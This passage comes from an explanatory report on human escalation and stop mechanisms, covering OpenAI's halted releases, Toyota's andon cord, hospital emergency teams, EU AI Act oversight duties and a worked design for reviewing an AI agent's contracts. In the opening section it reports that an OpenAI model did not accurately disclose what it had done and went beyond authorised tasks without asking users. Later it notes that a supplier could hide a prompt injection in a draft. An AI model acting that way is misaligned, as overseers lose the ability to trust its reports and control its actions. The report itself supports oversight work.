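OpenAI has also stopped work when it had commercial reasons to continue. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the internal model that had driven the Hugging Face attack. In August it was delaying the release of GPT-6 Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. In late September it announced a temporary halt to training its most capable models on tasks involving external tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

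OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, announcing on 28 September that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some internal tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

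OpenAI was under commercial pressure to release the model. Its annual conference for software developers was due the next day, and it competes with Anthropic for their business. The model was also better than its predecessors at completing demanding tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persistent enough to overcome obstacles.

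The concern arose from the internal tests, but the published accounts don't name the person who first raised it. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, attributes the decision only to the company. The accounts therefore don't show whether an employee had to argue against colleagues who wanted to launch or whether everyone agreed once they saw the results.

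Withholding the model may also have hurt OpenAI less than it appears. The company had introduced two other models the previous week and had more in development, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. After the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, another incident could have seriously damaged its reputation. OpenAI may have acted out of concern for safety, commercial self-interest or both.

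A release is also easier to stop than an evaluation. A new model stays unreleased until someone decides to launch it, and the company can test it beforehand. The evaluation on 27 June was already running and would continue unless someone acted on an unfamiliar warning and interrupted it. Jain said OpenAI wants models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. Both breaches happened during internal tests, where that bar did not apply.

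## Stop signals that people do use: the assembly-line cord and the hospital emergency call

In the OpenAI incidents, a warning had no effect until somebody decided to interrupt work already running. On a Toyota assembly line, by contrast, a worker's report of a problem stops the line unless somebody deals with it within seconds. Workers use this signal constantly, even though every stop reduces the plant's output. Hospitals have given nurses a similar way to call for help when a patient is getting worse, but the results are less certain.

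### What happens when a worker pulls the cord

Toyota calls the signal *andon*, Japanese for a paper lantern, after the signboard that lights up when a worker pulls a cord or presses a button. Suppose a worker has a minute for each job and finds, after 40 seconds, that a seatbelt bolt won't go in. She pulls the cord, music plays, and a numbered lamp shows her team leader where to go. The car keeps moving while the leader comes over. If they fix the bolt in the remaining 20 seconds, one of them pulls the cord again and the line doesn't stop. If they don't, the line stops at the "fixed position", the point where the job should have ended.

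Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's description of the fixed-position stop. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Liker and Meier, says the line stops roughly 5 to 30 seconds after a worker pulls the cord. Leaders and workers solve most problems in that time. Mark Graban, who writes the blog, is a consultant working on a book about why people stay quiet at work.

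The delay also lets the other workers finish their current jobs before the line stops at the fixed position. An immediate stop would interrupt them halfway and could cause new mistakes. Only one segment of the line stops, and small stocks of cars between segments, about ten minutes' worth in total, keep the others supplied for a while.

Gary Convis, a manager at NUMMI, a Californian car plant that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors, told Adler (1992), in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, that once a worker pulls the cord, the line stops unless the cord is pulled again. However, Shook (2010), in *How to Change a Culture*, writes that the line stops only after the team leader decides to let it. Shook worked for Toyota when NUMMI opened, so Toyota's practice may have varied. The difference matters when no leader comes, because under Shook's description a faulty car might move on down the line.

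### Why raising a doubt is cheap

The account manager in the opening example could raise her doubt only by delaying the contract. A worker who pulls the cord asks for help, and the plant pays for a stop only if that help isn't enough. The earlier cost model can show how much this changes. Let R be the cost of the leader's visit, S the cost of a stop and q the share of pulls that end in one. As before, p is the chance of an error, d the chance that a check catches it and L the loss it would cause. Pulling the cord is worthwhile for the company if

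p × d × L > R + q × S

Suppose, with invented figures, that d × L is $10,000, a visit costs $5, a stop costs $2,000 and one pull in 20 ends in a stop. A pull then costs $105 on average, so it is worth making whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%. If every pull stopped the line, that threshold would be about 20%, so the two-stage design makes much weaker doubts worth reporting.

But pulling the cord also has consequences for the worker. Graban points out that it lights a lamp with her station's number and brings a supervisor over, while nothing happens to her that day if she stays silent. He argues that the supervisor's reaction determines whether she pulls it again, particularly after a false alarm. He is arguing from experience, without a measured comparison, but his argument fits the model in which people weigh the personal consequences of speaking up against those of staying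 silent.

Toyota makes it easier for workers to pull the cord partly by making it a duty. Shook recalls that GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give NUMMI's workers the right to stop the line, and were told that it meant to give them the obligation. After visiting a Toyota plant in Japan, Graban reported in Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) that workers should pull the cord even when they only suspect a problem. A worker who follows that rule doesn't have to defend her judgement if the part turns out to be fine.

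The pace of work gives her another reason to pull the cord. According to Adler, NUMMI planned jobs to fill about 57 of every 60 seconds, compared with about 45 at the GM plant previously on the site. A worker with 15 spare seconds can often fix a small problem alone, but one with three usually needs help. Frequent pulls may therefore reflect little spare time as well as trust in managers.

### How often workers pull it

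Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, according to the BBC report *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007). Gemba Academy, a training company, gives a figure of 5,000 a day, more than ten times as many, citing Toyota's virtual tour of its Kentucky plant. The two figures may cover different lines, years or kinds of call, but by either count pulling the cord was routine.

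Convis estimated that NUMMI's final assembly line had about 100 cord pulls a day and 30 minutes of stoppage a shift. Those 30 minutes are about 6% of an eight-hour shift and, at one car a minute, could delay up to 30 cars. NUMMI's managers accepted the stoppages because a fault is usually cheaper to fix before other parts cover it.

Toyota doesn't stop the line for every defect, though. Graban's guide in Japan explained that managers weigh the cost of stopping against the cost of repairing the car later. Workers can replace a steering wheel at the end of the line, but they can't easily reach a wiring harness deep inside the car.

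### Plants where the cord hung unused

At Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled the cord only twice a week, according to the BBC report quoted in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). The report attributed the low number to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The two counts aren't adjusted for the number of workers or cars, but differences in those could hardly explain a thousandfold gap.

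Jeff Liker, author of several books on Toyota, gave Graban a fuller explanation. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff and created team leaders who were free to answer calls. Its finance department then decided to compare Dearborn with a Kentucky plant that built the same trucks without these team leaders, and warned that it might abolish the role unless the role proved its value. Liker believes the arrangement would have worked with more time but says he can't prove it. It's unclear from his account whether workers ever used the cord or, if they did, whether they stopped before or after the finance department's warning.

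Distance can discourage workers too. In 1995, at another American carmaker's plant near Detroit, Shook watched a worker attach the wrong part, realise it only after the car had moved on, and do nothing. The nearest button was about 30 paces away and would have stopped the entire line immediately. A supervisor would then have come, and Shook thought the worker probably wouldn't have liked the "help". If 30 paces take 20 seconds, walking there and back would also have taken 40 seconds from his work on the next car.

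In other plants, team leaders may be too busy to answer. A logistics employee at Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, wrote in a 2019 review that team leaders at a West Virginia plant were usually covering somebody else's station. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes this review alongside others from Ford, BMW and Mercedes-Benz workers who describe pressure to put output before quality. The reviews are an unsystematic sample from a public website, so they can't show how common the problem is.

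On his visit to Japan, Graban saw about one team leader for every eight workers. Suppose each of the eight pulls the cord three times in an eight-hour shift and every call takes two minutes. The leader then spends 48 minutes on calls, and about one call in ten comes while he is busy with another. If he also has to cover an absent worker's station for half the shift, about 55% of calls come while he is busy. The line then stops much more often or, if managers won't allow that, workers learn that pulling the cord achieves nothing. In Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026), Graban argues that people then stop using the signal even though it still works.

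### Blame and pressure at NUMMI

NUMMI offers the best evidence that the workers were not the obstacle. GM's old plant on the site had some of the company's worst quality and absenteeism of at least 20%. NUMMI hired 85% of its workers from the old plant and kept the same union. Absenteeism fell to between 2% and 2.5%, and quality rose to among the best in GM's system.

Shook credits the change to management and gives the cord as his best example. Supervisors who trained in Japan told him they most wanted to bring home the habit of asking "why" a problem had happened instead of "who" had caused it. Reporting a problem was protected, but Toyota's trainers still criticised people who repeated the same mistake. NUMMI also promised to lay people off only as a last resort.

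The comparison can't isolate the effect of the cord or of reduced blame, because Toyota changed the training, job design and employment terms too. The workforce also wasn't quite the "exact same workers" Shook describes, since some were new, and former employees who didn't join NUMMI may have differed from those who did.

The system could also weaken under production pressure. Bob Silva, a team leader from the union's minority faction, told Adler that group leaders had begun to run over and immediately pull the cord again, sometimes without asking what was wrong. He guessed that senior managers were tracking who caused downtime. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem was temporary.

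The weakness is the second pull, because a leader can use it to cancel a justified stop as well as an unnecessary one. A leader whose record suffers for every minute of downtime is in much the same position as naviHealth's coordinators with their targets. Convis took the gradual fall in pulls and stoppages as a sign of improving quality, but the fall, like a low override rate, could also mean that people had stopped raising problems.

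### The hospital emergency call

A rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, brings emergency specialists to a patient on an ordinary ward. The hospital sets written thresholds for vital signs, such as a dangerously low blood pressure. When a patient crosses one, any nurse may call the team without a senior doctor's consent. This bypasses the usual chain, in which a nurse tells a junior doctor, who may then have to find a senior one.

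The largest early test was the MERIT trial of 2005, which randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve introduced a medical emergency team and 11 continued without one, according to *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand*. After two months of baseline measurements, the 12 hospitals spent four months preparing staff and then ran the team for six months. The main outcome combined unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care, as a share of eligible patients, according to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*. Deaths and arrests counted only if the patient had no do-not-resuscitate order.

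The trial found no significant benefit. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* argues that the trial included too few hospitals, and that they differed too much from one another, to detect a benefit reliably. The result therefore doesn't prove the teams were useless.

Another possibility is that the written thresholds missed many of the patients who needed help. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care in MERIT had met the calling criteria. Even if nurses had called the team every time a patient crossed a threshold, those calls would not have covered most of these admissions.

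According to the protocol, staff in both groups of hospitals referred about 90% of patients who met the criteria to intensive care teams. The control hospitals did so without the new team, which suggests that the usual chain already reached specialists in most cases. That would leave the emergency call less to add. The percentage doesn't show how often nurses called the new team or how late the referrals came.

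Staff in MERIT's team hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions. The surgery study recorded 48.7 per 1,000 patients at a single hospital, along with lower long-term mortality. The study attributes the higher call rate to the hospital preparing staff for 12 months, compared with four in MERIT. But patients who have had major surgery are more likely to need urgent help than the average patient, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of preparation.

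The hospitals seem to have found the teams worthwhile, or at least hard to give up. All 12 hospitals that MERIT assigned a team still had one in 2007, and five of the 11 control hospitals had introduced one by 2005.

### What might make nurses call

A nurse may not call because she fears criticism if the patient turns out to be fine. She may also feel that calling is disloyal to the patient's doctors, since it can imply that they missed something and she has to work with them the next day. Or she may think she can cope without help, for example by giving oxygen and checking again in ten minutes. The call rate doesn't show which of these reasons applies, and each needs a different remedy.

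Making the call mandatory should help most with fear and loyalty, because the nurse can say she was following the rule. It helps less when the nurse thinks the patient will recover. Pilots similarly land despite a mandatory go-around rule when they consider the approach safe.

An automated alert doesn't depend on the nurse's willingness to call, but it can produce many false alarms. The EPOCH protocol points out that nobody knows how many patients in MERIT crossed a threshold and came to no harm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate seriously and half of them cross a threshold beforehand. If 5% of the other 980 also cross one, the system produces 59 alerts, 49 of them false. Staff who answer the false alarms may begin to respond more slowly, and the system still misses ten of the patients who deteriorate.

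Feedback could help nurses who think they can cope. If the team tells a nurse afterwards what it found, she can learn which patients were sicker than they looked. Thanking her for an unnecessary call matters too, for the same reason as on the assembly line.

There is some evidence that educating staff helps. *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests* reports that one teaching hospital had 4.06 cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions before it began introducing the team, and 2.45 while it was teaching staff about the team, which had not yet started work. The team's visits therefore couldn't have caused this fall. Staff may have learned to recognise deterioration earlier, although something else at the hospital may have changed at the same time. The rate fell further once the team was operating.

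MERIT can't show which of these remedies works best, because its hospitals introduced the thresholds, the team and the education as a package.

### How the two signals differ

| | Toyota's cord | Hospital emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the caller | A visit from her own team leader, who expects such calls | A visit from outside specialists, which may look like criticism of the ward's doctors |
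| Speed of answer | Usually seconds, from someone a few steps away | Minutes, from elsewhere in the hospital |
| If the caller stays silent | The faulty car moves on | The ward's treatment continues |
| If nobody answers | The line stops | The patient may get worse |

The last row shows why hospitals can't simply copy the cord. A hospital can't pause an illness the way a plant can safely hold a car at a fixed position, so a fast answer matters even more. Yet Graban describes a hospital that routed its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox or to a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

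Nurses also get less practice than assembly workers. On a ward with 1,000 admissions a year and 30 nurses, each nurse would make a call about once every three and a half years at MERIT's rate. At NUMMI, even if all of the roughly 2,000 workers had shared the 100 daily pulls, each would have pulled the cord about once every 20 working days. A nurse making her first call can't know how people will react, whereas an assembly worker has seen how they react to a pull many times.

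### What doesn't carry over to AI agents

The cord suits a process that moves at the speed of its workers. In the 20 seconds between a pull and a stop, the faulty car travels a few metres and stays inside the factory. An agent can do much more in that time, as OpenClaw did in Summer Yue's inbox, and some of its actions may be irreversible. A company that copied the delay without holding back such actions would give the agent time to do more damage.

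The reason for the delay may not apply either. Toyota lets the line run on because an abrupt stop disrupts many people's work. Holding one contract disrupts very little, so an agent can hold it as soon as the account manager raises a doubt, and the lawyer can release it later. Halting an agent halfway through moving customer records is more like stopping a worker in the middle of a job, so it may be safer to let the agent finish the current record first.

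Toyota's staffing is harder to copy. A Toyota leader can judge a loose bolt in seconds because he knows the job and can see the car. A lawyer may need two hours to judge a liability clause, and few companies could keep a lawyer free for every eight account managers. So a quick first response would have to come from someone who can confirm that the contract is on hold but can't yet say whether the clause is acceptable.

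## What the law requires of a power to override

Toyota chose to let its assembly workers stop the line. The European Union's AI Act will require a similar power for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires companies to build these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign suitable people to oversee them.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and asylum, and Annex I lists product safety laws. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the contract agent in the opening example probably wouldn't.

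A company can't avoid the duties by having a person approve each decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. But the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and the company supplying the system judges the risk itself. One exemption requires that the system not influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support people may still influence them through automation bias.

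### What overseers must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". A button that only cuts the power might not be enough for an agent halfway through moving customer records.

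These powers don't require a person to approve every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets human oversight under Article 14 as the ability to intervene without being involved in each case. But a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. That could recreate the approval fatigue seen with coding agents.

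Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to the serious consequences of an incorrect match.

| Part of the pathway | Most high-risk systems | Remote biometric identification |
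|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The overseer's own judgement | Every match the deployer wants to act on |
| Recipient | The people assigned to oversight | At least two people |
| Deadline | None set | None set |
| Default on silence | None set, so the system may proceed | The deployer may not act |

If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both would confirm 4% of them. In practice, both may struggle with the same lookalikes, so the figure would probably fall between 4% and 20%. Separate verification matters because the figure would stay at 20% if the second reviewer copied the first.

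The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can be especially harmful in these areas because it could lead to an arrest.

### When the duties apply

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. The law firm Cooley says that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and extended the deadlines. The oversight requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

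The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission wanted to wait for technical standards, guidance and qualified inspection bodies. The duties have not materially changed.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. The Commission planned separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do. The classification guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

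A European standard on human oversight is also in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and accepted public comments until 7 October. The draft's headings include "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias", so it may fill some of the gaps in the Act. But BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3* describes the document as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so an employer that only sets its reviewers' targets may not be its main audience.

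### Thirty seconds and an override button

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends whether to grant loans, and a reviewer can override each recommendation with a button. Her target is 840 applications in a seven-hour day, or 30 seconds each. Checking a doubtful application against the customer's documents takes five minutes. If she checks 5% of applications this way, she has about 16 seconds for each of the others, and if she checks 10%, she has no time left for the rest.

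The bank can reasonably argue that it complies. The button works in every case, and Article 14 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to use their powers. The European Commission's *Article 26* also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, which could include setting staff levels and targets.

But the button provides only one of the required abilities. The reviewer must also be able to interpret the output and detect anomalies, and 16 seconds is probably too short if a proper check takes five minutes. Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal test, so warning reviewers about automation bias isn't enough if the warning doesn't work. However, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that nobody has defined how effective oversight must be.

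Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which did not set the target. The case against the bank rests on Article 26, which requires it to give overseers "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Time fits most naturally under "support", because even a well-trained reviewer with full authority can't do the job without enough time. The bank's freedom to organise resources exists "for the purpose of implementing" oversight, so it shouldn't protect a target that makes oversight impossible.

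On this reading, the arrangement probably breaches Article 26. It might comply if each case needed only a quick check, or if doubtful applications didn't count towards the target. The provider could make this much clearer by specifying a review time in its instructions, which Article 26 requires the deployer to follow. But it has little commercial reason to, since a specified review time would make the system more expensive to use.

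Neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, and neither restricts targets or bonuses. The US rules on insurance denials have a similar gap. Article 14 does address automation bias, but a reviewer who knows about the bias still has only 30 seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that workload, which the deployer controls, can contribute to automation bias, yet the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties.

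Enforcement would also be difficult. A single decision rarely shows that automation bias influenced a reviewer, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the time stamps on many decisions. Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. The logs might show that the reviewer spent 16 seconds on each case, but not which decisions were wrong.

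*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from checklists to experiments. The bank could easily pass a checklist that covered only whether it had trained the reviewer and given her an override button. AESIA suggests a test with planted errors, run outside live operations so that the errors can't cause real harm. If the reviewer finds 18 of 20 errors with unlimited time but only 8 when she has 30 seconds per case, the problem is probably lack of time, not training. AESIA recommends realistic test cases but doesn't specify that reviewers should work at their normal pace.

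The bank may also have a problem under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice considered whether the automated score was decisive, even if a person could depart from it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make a decision that the GDPR treats as automated. That could still be lawful, because the GDPR allows such decisions in some circumstances, for instance when they are necessary for a contract or the customer consents.

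### Singapore's approach to agents

Singapore relies more on guidance. IMDA's national framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but it covers agents in any industry, including ones like the contract agent that probably fall outside the EU's high-risk rules. Its recommendations on when to involve a person and what to do if nobody answers, described earlier, are also more specific than the EU articles. It suggests tracking the override rate to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

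Banks also have guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB outlines two MAS documents. Under the AI risk-management guidelines, financial institutions should match their controls to their risk exposure and how they use AI. The Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework gives more detailed guidance on authorising and recording agents' actions and escalating them to people.

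MAS guidelines are not legally binding in themselves, but MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk. This gives a bank more reason to follow them than most companies have to follow IMDA's framework. Pan describes the runtime framework as guidance too. His summary of the two documents includes no limit on a reviewer's workload.

Pan argues that banks should measure whether each checkpoint catches serious problems, changes what the agent does or only adds delay. He would reserve human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient. He also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Halving review time there would cut those costs by more than a third, so a bank has a strong incentive to set targets like the reviewer's. MongoDB sells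 technology for AI applications and may benefit if companies automate more, but that doesn't weaken the case for measuring checkpoints.

### Responsibility without power

In Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, says that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions without the understanding or time to influence them, which sets them up for failure. She also argues that people are poor at checking an algorithm's accuracy but better at giving those affected a hearing, so oversight should assign people tasks they can do well.

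AESIA's guide partly supports this concern by describing the final responsibility as "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". Yet Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer. If the bank's reviewer has too little time, the bank has failed to support her. It may still blame her and treat the button as proof that it met its own duties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as sufficient proof that they have met the oversight duty in Article 26.

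The articles could also help employees. If Article 26 applied to a system like Poland's algorithm for sorting job seekers, an advisor whose manager prohibited overrides could reply that the law requires her to have the authority to disagree. The manager would have to defend an instruction that could expose the organisation to a fine, and the advisor would no longer seem merely uncooperative.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A reviewer's written report could provide that reason, and a manager who ignored it would find it harder to claim later that nobody knew of the risk.

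Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the reviewer can override it, but it doesn't protect her from a poor appraisal if she does. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but overriding a loan recommendation doesn't count as reporting a breach.

The legal authority therefore helps most when a manager openly forbids overrides. It does less for the bank's reviewer, whose manager can tell her to use the button whenever she likes and still expect 840 cases by the end of the day. Pilots also have full authority to go around but seldom use it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) lists attention and motivation among the conditions for effective oversight, alongside knowledge and the ability to affect the outcome.

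## Designing an escalation pathway for an AI agent: a worked example

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum review time, so a company has to set its own. It also has to decide who answers the agent's questions, who pays for a delay and what happens if nobody replies. The example below shows these choices for a fictional company, using made-up figures.

The software company from the opening example now also uses an AI agent for contracts with its suppliers. The agent reads each draft, recommends whether to sign and can send the signed contract. In the last week of the quarter, it recommends signing 400 contracts. Many cover hardware or services that the sales teams have promised to customers, and the company can't count those customers' orders until it signs with the supplier, so the account manager's commission depends on some of these contracts too.

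Two lawyers each have 30 hours for review that week, or 3,600 minutes between them. If they review all 400 contracts, they have nine minutes for each. A proper check takes 20 minutes, so they have time for only 180. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking an agent's legal work requires a qualified practitioner, so other staff can't take the other 220.

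### Which contracts need a lawyer

The company sorts the contracts by how much it could lose and whether it could get out of the contract afterwards.

| Possible loss | Company can cancel free of charge within 30 days | Company can't cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 210 contracts: the agent signs | 50 contracts: the agent notifies the account manager a day ahead, then signs |
| $50,000 or more | 40 contracts: the agent signs, and a lawyer checks within 30 days | 100 contracts: a lawyer checks before the agent signs |

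The lawyers can postpone 40 of the large contracts until after the deadline because the company can still cancel them. But cancelling may annoy the supplier and leave a customer waiting.

To compare this plan with the alternatives, suppose 2% of contracts contain a serious error, which costs $500,000 on average in a large contract and $10,000 in a small one. Suppose also that a lawyer catches 60% of these errors in a 20-minute review and 30% in a nine-minute review.

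| Plan | Errors caught, out of 8 | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 contracts, 9 minutes each | 2.4 | $436,000 |
| 180 contracts chosen at random, 20 minutes each | 2.2 | $392,000 |
| The 140 large contracts, 20 minutes each | 1.7 | $840,000 |

Checking the large contracts catches the fewest errors but prevents almost twice as much loss. The 40 postponed checks account for about $240,000 of the prevented loss and take another 800 minutes after the quarter ends. Checking everything would be better only if a nine-minute check caught about 58% of errors, nearly as many as a full check.

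Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes guidance on the same choice. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, has them notify an operator of medium-risk ones and requires approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Following it would add the 50 small contracts the company can't cancel to those that need approval. Checking them would save an expected $6,000 but take almost 17 hours of the lawyers' busiest week, so the company accepts the risk of leaving them unchecked.

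AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter. It warns against sending every action to a person, but its baseline requires a reviewer even for low-risk changes, and tighter approval for financial transactions and external communications. Sending a signed contract is arguably both, so a company following the baseline literally could send all 400 contracts to the lawyers.

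The same guidance recommends fixed rules for rating risk, because a prompt injection could make a language model underrate an action's risk. A supplier could hide such an injection in a draft, so the company takes the value and cancellation terms from its purchasing records, which a person has entered, rather than from the agent's summary.

People can get around fixed rules too. A salesperson could split a $90,000 contract into two of $45,000, so the system adds up all contracts with the same supplier in a quarter. It also returns any draft based on outdated standard terms to the agent and sends any small contract with an altered liability clause to a lawyer. The agent can also ask for help when it is unsure or missing information.

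The lawyers' week then looks like this:

| Work | Contracts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Large contracts the company can't cancel | 100 | 2,000 |
| Small contracts with an altered liability clause | 15 | 300 |
| Questions from staff or the agent that need a lawyer | 20 | 400 |
| Test contracts with planted errors | 10 | 200 |
| Unassigned | | 700 |

The unassigned time looks wasteful, but contracts don't arrive evenly. Together the lawyers can check 36 a day, and 50 might arrive on Thursday.

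### What the lawyers read

The lawyers report to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, and their pay doesn't depend on sales. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, so the company doesn't give the lawyers a daily quota of contracts. However, the lawyers may be too cautious, because they know less about the deal than the sales team and lose nothing if it is late.

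For each contract, a lawyer receives a one-page case file. Suppose a supplier offers three years of web hosting for $480,000. The page might contain:

- **Proposed action:** sign by 4 p.m. on Thursday. The company can't cancel for 12 months.
- **Evidence against signing:** clause 14 limits the supplier's liability to one month's fees, while the company's standard is 12 months' fees. The limit falls from $160,000 to about $13,300.
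- **Not checked:** the appendix on service credits, which the agent couldn't open.
- **If nobody answers:** the contract stays unsigned.

A separate program looks for evidence against signing, without access to the agent's reasoning. The lawyer writes a provisional view of the clause before seeing the agent's recommendation. This takes extra time, and the program may miss the same problem as the agent. A lawyer might also read only the page, so the system makes the full contract available and records whether the lawyer opens it.

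AWS would include the agent's reasoning in the review request, which helps a reviewer follow a complicated decision. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgement. Showing the lawyer the reasoning after they give a provisional view still provides the information but reduces the risk of anchoring.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes rules on wording. When a request offers several options, the system should list them in random or alphabetical order and describe their consequences neutrally. It may say that an action will delete a booking record, but not that it will "unfortunately" do so. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not a standard. The case file follows the rule on neutral wording, but puts the evidence against signing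 first because the agent has already recommended signing.

### Asking for help before the deadline

The agent signs contracts once a day, at 4 p.m. Until then, anyone working on a contract can press "ask for help" and type one line. A contracts assistant in the legal department answers within 30 minutes. The assistant can confirm that a clause is on the company's list of approved wordings, or pass the question to a lawyer.

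Meanwhile, the sales team can keep negotiating and preparing the order. If the assistant or a lawyer settles the question by 4 p.m., asking has caused no delay. As with Toyota's cord, the process stops only if the problem is still unresolved at a set point. But a contract ready at 10 a.m. waits six hours even if nobody has a question.

If the company expects 60 questions that week and the assistant spends five minutes on each, the questions take five hours. The assistant settles 40 and forwards the 20 in the lawyers' schedule.

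A lawyer must decide by 4 p.m. on the working day after receiving a contract. To get a decision before the quarter ends on Friday, the contract must arrive by 4 p.m. on Thursday, so sales teams lose a day of negotiation. If more than 36 contracts are waiting at that point, the assistant immediately tells the account managers whose contracts may miss the quarter.

If one lawyer doesn't answer, the question goes to the other and then to the general counsel's deputy. If none of them answers, a contract the company can't cancel stays unsigned. A contract it can cancel goes ahead, and a lawyer follows up on the question within the 30 days.

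The published proposals mostly agree that the action should wait if no reviewer responds. AWS describes blocking the action as the typical fallback. An earlier version of Sato's draft requires a company to choose in advance whether the system suspends the action or ends the agent's session when every reviewer on the list stays silent. If the company hasn't chosen, the system suspends the action. A reviewer can ask for more time only once, and for no longer than the original period. The company in this example also adopts this limit, so that a lawyer can't postpone a decision on a contract indefinitely.

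As in the opening example, checking a large contract saves $6,000 on average, so the check is worthwhile even if the delay costs $1,000. But if waiting until Monday means the supplier raises its price by $30,000, the company would do better to sign without the check, so it needs a procedure for exceptions.

### Who pays for the delay

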